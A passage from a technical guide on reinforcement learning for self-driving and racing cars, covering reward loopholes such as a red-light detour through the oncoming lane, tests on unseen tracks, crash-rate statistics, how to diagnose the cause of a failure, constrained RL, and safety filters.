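The reward formulas show why a detour through the oncoming lane was attractive. For the tests, the team set the penalties to their highest training values. At these values, the penalty is 1 point for crossing the line at red and about 0.025 points per step, or 0.25 per second, for driving against the direction of a lane. A one-second detour therefore incurs a quarter of the penalty for crossing the line. Whether it also yields more reward than waiting for green depends on the discount factor and the length of the wait. For many drivers in training, the penalty for the detour was even smaller, because half of them had a lane-direction weight of less than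 a tenth of the maximum.

Sisask et al. were surprised that GIGAFLOW had so few red-light violations, since as far as they know it models lights and penalties much as they do. The penalty for driving against traffic doesn't explain the difference, because at its highest weights GIGAFLOW's is about 0.28 points per second at 10 metres per second, close to Tartu's 0.25.

Stop signs had no penalty at all. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in the city, so the team treated every sign as a give-way sign. It reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

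- In 62 per cent, no other vehicle was at the junction or the car had no need to give way.
- In 24 per cent, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14 per cent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy had learned to avoid collisions, which the reward covers. The reward doesn't cover stopping at an empty junction, and the policy had not learned to do so. It is unclear whether GIGAFLOW penalised running stop signs. According to the main text it did, but the appendix describes only a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light. GIGAFLOW's policy committed almost no stop-sign violations in CARLA.

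### Giving way without human customs

The Tartu policy gives way to avoid a crash, but it doesn't follow the rule about who goes first. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. No cars crashed, but the main-road car, which had priority, gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63, so the lines seem to have had almost no influence. The same policy drove both cars, so these tests couldn't show what would happen if a human driver on the main road expected to go first.

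At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped for 39 per cent of people waiting at the kerb. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, drove behind them in 71 per cent, and drove across in front of them in the remaining 15 per cent. The reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians.

One rule that did emerge was to turn from the correct lane. In 128 tests where the policy had to change lanes before a turn, it started the turn from the wrong lane only once. However, it often changed lanes only 1 to 3 seconds before a left turn, which could surprise other drivers.

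### Blocked roads and unfamiliar bends

The policies left their planned route in 45 per cent of CARLA scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. They got stuck in 17 per cent, sometimes after pulling out to pass a vehicle and meeting another coming towards them. Both cars braked, and neither then moved out of the way. In self-play, a copy of the policy might have made room, but CARLA's simulated drivers didn't. The team concludes that its policies rely too heavily on cooperation from others.

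Other cars stopped halfway round a tight turn even though they had room to finish it. The team suspects that such turns were too unlike those in Tartu, but didn't test this by adding tight turns to the training map. If so, the cars failed in the same way as a racing policy that meets a type of bend its training track lacked.

Collisions were less of a problem in CARLA, where the Transformer hit 15 vehicles and one pedestrian over the three sets of routes, broadly in line with GIGAFLOW's rates. In Waymax, it collided in 2.2 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.43 per cent for GIGAFLOW. Of 56 Waymax failures the team examined, 45 per cent happened because the car drove too close to something. It hit the road edge, swung its rear into the edge while turning away, or left too little room when passing.

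### Why the gap has no single cause

The Tartu policies trained on a different map from the other system's, with smaller networks and much less driving. Their episodes were shorter and covered a smaller area, and their reward weighted waypoints differently. No experiment changed only one of these factors.

GIGAFLOW had an advantage in CARLA because it had practised on versions of the maps. But neither system trained on Waymax's maps, and the Transformer still collided about five times as often as GIGAFLOW there, so familiar roads can't explain the whole gap. The amount of driving can't explain it alone either, because the Transformer had an eleventh of the Deep Sets network's experience but half its collision rate in Waymax. Larger networks did little better in the team's preliminary experiments, although this might change with longer training.

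More training could help a lot. The Transformer's 57 years of driving are only 0.6 per cent of GIGAFLOW's total. In one of GIGAFLOW's tests, several lanes of traffic had to merge into one. After 1 per cent of the training, cars in the far lane still didn't merge reliably, but after 10 per cent they all did. A useful next experiment would be to train the Tartu system on GIGAFLOW's maps, with the same network and amount of driving. If the tight-turn failures disappeared but the red-light detours remained, that would separate the map's effect from the reward's.

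### Better reward terms or some human driving

More training is unlikely to fix the red-light detour. The policy loses less reward by taking the detour than by crossing the line, so a better-trained policy might use it more often. Sisask et al. suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses. They also suggest penalising cars that pass a pedestrian who is waiting to cross.

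Giving way is harder to write as a formula. The team has not yet found a general method for deciding whether a car gave way at a stop line. It therefore suggests adding human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

Their method first trains a small network to imitate recorded human drivers. This network, the *anchor*, then stays fixed while a second policy learns by self-play. The reward is very simple: 1 point for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing else. Training also applies a penalty when the policy's choices differ from the anchor's:

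penalty = 0.075 × Σ h(a) ln(h(a)/π(a))

Here h(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to it. Suppose the anchor slows down for a merging car 90 per cent of the time and keeps going 10 per cent of the time. A policy that does the same has no penalty. One that slows down half the time has a penalty of 0.028, and one that slows down only 5 per cent of the time has a penalty of 0.18. The policy can still depart from human habits if doing so earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

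The team trained its policies on 20 billion steps and tested them on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users followed their recorded paths. An *at-fault* collision is one that the policy's car caused.

| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
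| Self-play with 3 hours of human driving | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. On its own, the anchor completed only 37 per cent of these scenes without a collision or leaving the road, so the policy needed both self-play and the human data. *SPACeR* (2025) had already combined self-play with a model of human driving, but that model was trained on the full Waymo dataset.

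The remaining collisions were also milder. With self-play alone, 23 per cent of the policy's at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely. Adding human data reduced this share to 2 per cent. The policy trained with human data also drove less hurriedly, averaging 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone. Discounting rewards early arrival, and the anchor partly offset this incentive.

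However, the policy left the road more than twice as often. Counting these cases and all collisions, the failure rate was about 3.3 per cent for self-play alone and 3.4 per cent with 30 minutes of human data, so the total didn't fall until the team used more data. The policy may have left the road more often partly because the anchor learned from the recordings to drive close to the edge. When the team replayed human drives in the simulator, rounding each action to the nearest one available, the car left the road in 1.2 per cent of them.

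These results also don't show that human data would fix the failures seen in Tartu. The policy doesn't observe traffic lights, and the tests don't count red-light or stop-sign violations. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. All the tests took place in simulation, and recorded drivers can't respond to a car that breaks their driving customs.

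A team may also have no human driving data for a new city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes adapting a policy by self-play on the new city's map, much as the Tartu team trained on its own city's map. The map shows the local junctions and bends, but not the local drivers' habits. For Tartu, it would be reasonable to write penalties for rules that a program can check, such as stopping at red, and to use a little local driving data for customs such as giving way. Neither Sisask et al. nor Cornelisse and colleagues have tested that combination.

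## Testing on unseen tracks, finding the cause and choosing the repair

The Tartu team found the red-light detour by testing its policy on unfamiliar roads and then watching recordings of the violations. Racing policies need the same two steps, because a crash count alone isn't enough to decide whether to change the reward or the training tracks.

### Setting up the test

Most of the work of a fair test comes before training starts:

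1. Set the test tracks aside before anyone tunes the reward. Use a separate group of *validation* tracks to choose between versions of the policy.
2. Include layouts harder than any in training, with tighter bends, quicker left-right sequences or a narrower road.
3. Vary the starting position, the grip and the vehicle. Green and colleagues moved their drone's starting point at random by up to 0.8 metres along each horizontal axis and 0.6 metres vertically.
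4. Run a conventional controller on the same tracks, to show how hard they are for a driver that hasn't memorised anything.
5. Save every observation, action and reward, so that the team can score the failures afterwards.

Results on harder tracks should be reported separately from results on new tracks of a familiar kind. Green and colleagues used 31 generated tracks and nine human designs. An overall success rate of about 70 per cent on that mixture could mean 70 per cent on both kinds, or 80 per cent on the generated tracks and 35 per cent on the human designs. Someone who plans to race on human-designed tracks would want to know the success rate on those tracks alone.

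### Separate figures for completion, crashes and lap time

A score that combines success rate and lap time can hide crashes. Green and colleagues score drone policies by dividing success rate by lap time. A policy that always finishes and laps in 5 seconds scores 0.2, and so does one that crashes 30 per cent of the time but laps in 3.5 seconds when it finishes. The score is reasonable for ranking racing policies in simulation, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether to fly a real drone.

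An evaluation should therefore report completion rate, crashes per kilometre and lap time separately. Counting crashes per kilometre makes results from tracks of different lengths comparable. One crash in ten laps is one per 38 kilometres on the full-sized Thruxton circuit in England, but one per 600 metres on a 60-metre track for model cars.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a policy has an unknown probability p of crashing on each run. The chance that it completes n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the *95 per cent upper limit*, the highest crash probability still reasonably compatible with seeing no crashes in n runs. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

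| Runs, all without a crash | 95% upper limit on crash probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same rule works for distance. After 300 kilometres without a crash, the upper limit is about one crash per 100 kilometres.

If some of n runs fail, the uncertainty in the success rate s is roughly 2√(s(1 − s)/n). The best policy of Song and colleagues completed 974 of 1,000 random tracks, so the uncertainty is about 0.01. Its true success rate on tracks from the same generator is probably between 96.4 and 98.4 per cent.

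Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but repeated laps of one track are not, because a policy that gets round a bend once will probably do so again. Green and colleagues flew six laps on each of four real tracks without a failure. If these count as 24 independent laps, the upper limit on the failure rate is 12 per cent, but if they count as four tracks, it is 53 per cent. The second figure fits better with their simulations, where the policy failed on about 30 per cent of flights over the wider set of tracks. A policy that fails on 30 per cent of tracks still has about a one-in-four chance of finishing four tracks picked at random (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

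The wider set has the same problem. It has 1,000 simulated flights, 25 on each of 40 tracks. If the flights were all independent, the uncertainty would be about 3 percentage points. If all 25 flights on a track always had the same result, there would be only 40 independent results, and the uncertainty would be nearly 15 points. The actual uncertainty is somewhere in between, so adding tracks helps more than adding flights on the same tracks.

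These limits also apply to only one trained policy. To judge a reward or a set of training tracks, a team has to repeat the training, because another run with the same settings may produce a policy that drives better or worse.

### Learn-to-Race and its held-out track

In the Learn-to-Race benchmark, Herman and colleagues provide two British circuits, Thruxton and Anglesey, for training and reserve the North Road circuit at Las Vegas for testing. Drivers may practise on the test circuit for an hour beforehand, so the benchmark measures quick adaptation rather than strictly zero-shot driving. The table shows how much of a three-lap run each driver completed, with its average speed in brackets.

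| Driver | Thruxton | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% (171 km/h) | 100% (114 km/h) |
| Model predictive controller (MPC) | 100% (45 km/h) | 69.5% (41 km/h) |
| SAC policy | 31.1% (51 km/h) | 11.8% (22 km/h) |
| Random commands | 0.5% (12 km/h) | 1.0% (9 km/h) |

The MPC can't have memorised Thruxton, although the team did tune it there. Its drop at Las Vegas, and the human experts' lower speed there, suggest that the test track is harder. This probably also explains part of the SAC policy's drop.

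One of the benchmark's measures, *trajectory admissibility*, also gives a misleading ranking. It is 1 minus the square root of the share of time that the car spends with exactly one wheel off the drivable area. At Las Vegas, the SAC policy scored 0.95 (0.25 per cent of the time) and the human experts scored 0.88 (1.4 per cent). The policy ranked higher even though it had stopped, while the humans were driving close to the edge at racing speed.

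*Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition with stricter separation. Anglesey became the validation track, and teams could reach Las Vegas only through the competition's server. The organisers also divided each track into segments. A car that fails in one segment restarts from a standstill at the next, so one bad bend no longer determines the whole result. However, a standing start makes the next segment easier than entering it at racing speed.

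All eight finalists on the single-camera leaderboard completed every segment at Thruxton without an infraction. At Las Vegas, five did so again, and the other three completed 67, 10 and 0 per cent. The entrant that completed nothing had averaged 116 km/h at Thruxton. The fastest entrant at Thruxton averaged 152 km/h there but only 45 km/h at Las Vegas.

Francis and colleagues report that the best teams in the competition used a network to find the road in the camera image and conventional software, not a learned policy, to drive. *Learn 2 Rage* (2024), an account by one of the winners, describes a more direct reinforcement learning approach that was much less successful. The competition is still good evidence that perfect results on a training track are a poor guide to results on a new one, but it doesn't show how well reinforcement learning by itself generalises.

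Repeated attempts also made Las Vegas less of an unseen track. The leaderboard lists 6 to 45 entries for each finalist, and a team that sees its score after every attempt can tune its system to a track it has never downloaded. To avoid this, an engineer should keep some tracks out of all scoring until the end.

The competition breaks ties with another combined score, which adds two terms. The first is the team's speed divided by the fastest team's. The second is 1 minus the ratio of the team's practice infractions to the median number. If the median is 4, a team with the top speed and two infractions gets the same score as a team with half that speed and no infractions.

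### Finding the cause of a failure

A team can trace a failure with the following steps:

1. Check that the test and the training reward define the offence in the same way.
2. Create a safe run that differs as little as possible from the failed one. In a simulator, restart the car just before the offence and let a person or a conventional controller drive it through safely.
3. Score both runs with the full training reward, including its discount factor and termination rules.
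4. If the failed run scores higher, the cause is a reward error.
5. If it scores lower, run the policy again on its training tracks. Similar failures there point to unfinished training. If the policy drives well there, the cause is a generalisation failure.

Skipping the definition check can waste a lot of work, as the mismatch over red lights in CARLA showed. Definitions of leaving the track also differ in racing. The Gran Turismo reward of Vasco and colleagues penalises a car with at least three tyres outside the track limits, whereas Learn-to-Race ends the episode when two wheels leave the drivable area. A policy trained under the three-tyre rule could learn to put two wheels off the track, which would fail a Learn-to-Race test.

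Comparing a single pair of runs can mislead if the policy takes a risk that only sometimes ends in a crash. In the earlier example, late braking scored higher on average as long as it caused a crash less than about one time in twenty, yet any single run that ends in a crash scores below the safe run. The team should therefore replay the same moment many times, with small changes in speed and position, and compare the average returns. If late braking causes a crash in 2 per cent of the replays, it scores higher on average, and the cause is a reward error. If it causes a crash in 20 per cent, braking earlier scores higher, and the policy has failed to generalise.

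The last step suggests that the car stopped at Las Vegas because its training was unfinished. Herman and colleagues report that the policy hadn't finished a lap at Thruxton either, even after more than a million training steps, because it failed at a difficult section near the finish line. Its reward also included a bonus for staying near the centre of the track, which may have increased the reward for stopping until the episode ended for lack of progress.

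### A corner-cutting case worked through

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre along the centre line and subtracts 2 points for each tenth of a second the car spends outside the track limits. Training episodes last a fixed time, and rewards are not discounted. On an unseen track, the car drives straight across a *chicane*, a quick left-right pair of bends.

The team scores ten seconds of driving, beginning just before the chicane. The failed run advances 210 metres and spends 0.8 seconds outside the limits, so it earns 210 − 16 = 194 points. In the safe run, the car slows down, follows the road and advances 185 metres, for 185 points. The failed run scores 9 points more, so this is a reward error. The shortcut gains 25 metres and puts the car outside the limits for eight time steps, so a penalty of more than 25/8, or about 3.1 points per step, would make the safe run score higher. The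 team raises the penalty to 5, which lowers the failed run's score to 170 points, and trains the policy again.

Now suppose the penalty had been 5 from the start. The shortcut scores 15 points less than the safe run, so the reward ranks them correctly. The team sends the policy through the training chicanes 200 times. If it cuts the chicane on 30 of those runs, training is unfinished, or the policy can't observe a chicane early enough to slow down. If it never does, the new chicane is probably unlike the ones in training. The team might find that its two bends are 15 metres apart, while the closest pair in training was 40. They can test this explanation by adding tighter chicanes to the training tracks and retraining.

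Comparing the runs over ten seconds exposes the reward error because episodes have a fixed length, so a car that takes the shortcut uses the time it saves to earn more progress. Comparing them over the same stretch of road would hide the error, since both runs would earn the same progress and the shortcut would only lose points in penalties.

### Matching the repair to the cause

The right repair depends on what the team finds.

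| Finding | Repair | How to check the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The failed run scores higher | Change the reward | Score both runs again, then retrain and retest |
| The failed run scores lower, and the policy also fails on training tracks | Train for longer or improve the observations | See whether failures on the training tracks become rarer |
| The failed run scores lower, and the policy drives well on training tracks | Add similar tracks, grip or vehicles to training | Test on other new tracks of that kind |
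| Even a rare failure would be unacceptable | Add a limit outside the reward | Count how often it acts, and test it with its assumptions wrong |

A limit outside the reward can apply to the policy's average behaviour during training, or to each action as the car drives.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

*Constrained reinforcement learning* measures good driving by the return and totals violations separately as a *cost*, which might add 1 for each crash. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost stays within a limit. The engineer can therefore set an acceptable crash rate instead of guessing the penalty that would produce it.

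The Lagrangian method is a common way to find the penalty automatically. The policy trains on its reward minus λ times the cost. After each batch of driving, the algorithm raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. With a limit of 0.01 crashes per episode, a measured rate of 0.05 and a step size of 100, λ rises by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4 points. It keeps rising until the crash rate falls to the limit.

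Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* that this is difficult in practice because the algorithm needs varied experience, including violations, to estimate how often a changed policy would break the limit. *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls constrained policy optimisation, a standard method, quite challenging to use in racing, and notes that racing researchers commonly add a separate safety module. Leng and colleagues' limits on rotation and sliding are a racing example of constraints that apply during learning.

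A constraint limits the average cost over the training tracks only, so a policy that meets a 1 per cent crash limit on those tracks can crash much more often on new ones.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each action before the car carries it out. If the action would leave the car unable to avoid a crash, the filter substitutes a safe action.

This decision requires knowing the car's speed as well as its distance to the track edge. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 36 metres to stop from 24 metres per second. If it is 30 metres from a wall and has no room to steer away, it can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

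*Reachability analysis* accounts for speed by giving each state x a safety value:

V(x) = max over all possible commands of (min over future time of the distance to the edge)

For each sequence of commands, the calculation finds the car's smallest distance from the edge, counting distances beyond the edge as negative. V is that distance for the best sequence. In the example, V is 5 metres at the lower speed and −6 metres at the higher one. The filter leaves the policy in control as long as V stays above a chosen margin.

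According to Chen and colleagues, the exact calculation is practical only for systems with up to four or five state variables. They tried two ways round this at Thruxton in Learn-to-Race. One filter calculated V from a simplified model of the car and its exact position. The other trained a network to estimate V from the camera image and speed. At each step, training moves this estimate towards

(1 − γ) × distance to the edge + γ × min(distance to the edge, estimate for the next state).

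Because of the minimum, a low safety value in the next state gives the current state a low value too, even if the car is still far from the edge.

The calculated filter helped a great deal at first. Random commands completed 0.5 per cent of a lap without the filter and more than 80 per cent with it, when the margin was at least 4.2 metres. A SAC policy at the start of training completed about 5 per cent without the filter and nearly 80 per cent with it. However, the filter braked so hard and so often that the car averaged less than 10 km/h.

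As training continued, the policy with the calculated filter completed less of the lap. It learned to drive faster without triggering the filter. When the filter did act, its supposedly safest action was to brake fully while steering towards the centre line. At the higher speed, this made the car lose grip and spin. The filter's model of the car was wrong in the situations where the filter had to intervene.

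The learned filter recovered more smoothly and worked with a smaller margin of 3 metres. But a network's estimate of a state can be wrong, so this filter offers no guarantee. Chen and colleagues trained and tested everything at Thruxton, so the results don't show how either filter would work on an unseen track.

### A supervisor for learning on a real car

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, used a filter to let a physical tenth-scale car learn without crashing. Their supervisor works as follows:

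1. It divides a map of the track into 2.5-centimetre squares and the car's heading into 41 directions. At first, every combination on the road counts as safe.
2. For each safe state, it tries nine steering angles. If none leads to another safe state, it removes the state from the list.
3. It repeats this until the list stops changing. From any remaining state, the car can always stay on the road.
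4. While the car drives, the supervisor predicts where the policy's next action would take it. If that state isn't on the list, the supervisor steers towards the centre line.

Each intervention ended the episode and gave the policy a reward of −1, the only reward it received. Ending the episode kept the training data consistent, because after an intervention the car's next position no longer follows from the action the policy chose.

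The car learned in two laps at a constant 2 metres per second. This took about 800 time steps, or ten minutes including pauses for computation, and the car never crashed. After the team removed the supervisor, the policy drove a smoother and shorter lap than a policy trained in simulation (61.6 metres against 65.7). It also completed laps of a second track.

In simulation, supervised training took 6,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for conventional training. On one track, with the supervisor removed, the resulting policies completed 95 per cent of test laps and crashed on the rest. Conventionally trained policies completed 70 per cent. But the two methods used different rewards, so the supervisor may not explain the whole difference.

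The constant speed made the problem much easier, because the supervisor never had to decide when to brake. Even so, its grid has 65,600 states for each square metre of track, and adding ten possible speeds would multiply that by ten. In *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Evans (2023) extended the method to varying speeds in simulation. The policies again trained without crashing, but chose conservative speeds. He validated the method on the physical car only at constant speed.

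### Filters in work from 2025 and 2026

Some filters predict a short way ahead while the car drives, instead of using a precomputed list of safe states. The racing filter in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) considers 57 actions close to the proposed one. For each, it predicts what would happen if the car took that action and then braked while steering towards the centre line. Of the actions that keep the car at least 2 centimetres inside the track edge for 15 time steps, it chooses the one closest to the proposed action. The policies in that paper learn by imitation, but such a filter could also check a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Because the prediction is short, it gives little assurance when the car is going too fast to stop within that time.

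*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests filters on a simulated car that has to avoid hazards. A filter that predicts a safe stop is provably valid in this setting, because the car is safe once it has stopped. A filter that uses a learned safety value greatly reduced violations during training but had no guarantee. Stopping is less clearly safe in a race, where another car may hit a stationary one.

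Learning an accurate safety value for a racing car is still hard. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) needed more computing time and data for a tenth-scale car with seven state variables than for a quadrotor with 13.

A filter trained by reinforcement learning also needs a carefully designed reward. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter's reward subtracts a fixed penalty for breaking a limit and a second penalty that grows with the square of any change to the proposed action. If the fixed penalty is 10 and the weight on changes is 1, a correction of size 4 loses 16 points, so the filter scores higher on that step by allowing the violation. The filter's reward should therefore go through the same checks as a driving reward.

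### What a filter needs to work

A filter needs a valid model of the vehicle and the location of the track edge. In the earlier example of a car braking for a bend, a filter that assumes good grip would intervene about 7 metres too late on the slippery surface. Assuming poor grip is safer but makes the car brake early everywhere.

The supervisor on the model car also needs a map of each new track and the car's position on it. If the position is wrong by 20 centimetres, so is the predicted distance to the edge. A filter that works from camera images doesn't need the map, but it may misjudge an unfamiliar track for the same reasons as the policy.

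A filter also does not correct the reward. In the chicane example, a policy trained with the original penalty would keep steering toward the shortcut, and the car would depend on the filter at every chicane. Teams should therefore report the number of filter interventions per kilometre and test the policy in simulation with the filter off.

After any repair, the team needs fresh test tracks, because a track that has guided a repair is no longer unseen. If it has 60 tracks in reserve for three rounds of testing, it would make sense to save most of them for the final round. An even split would give each round 20 tracks, and one crash-free run on each of 20 tracks still leaves an upper limit of 14 per cent on the crash probability.
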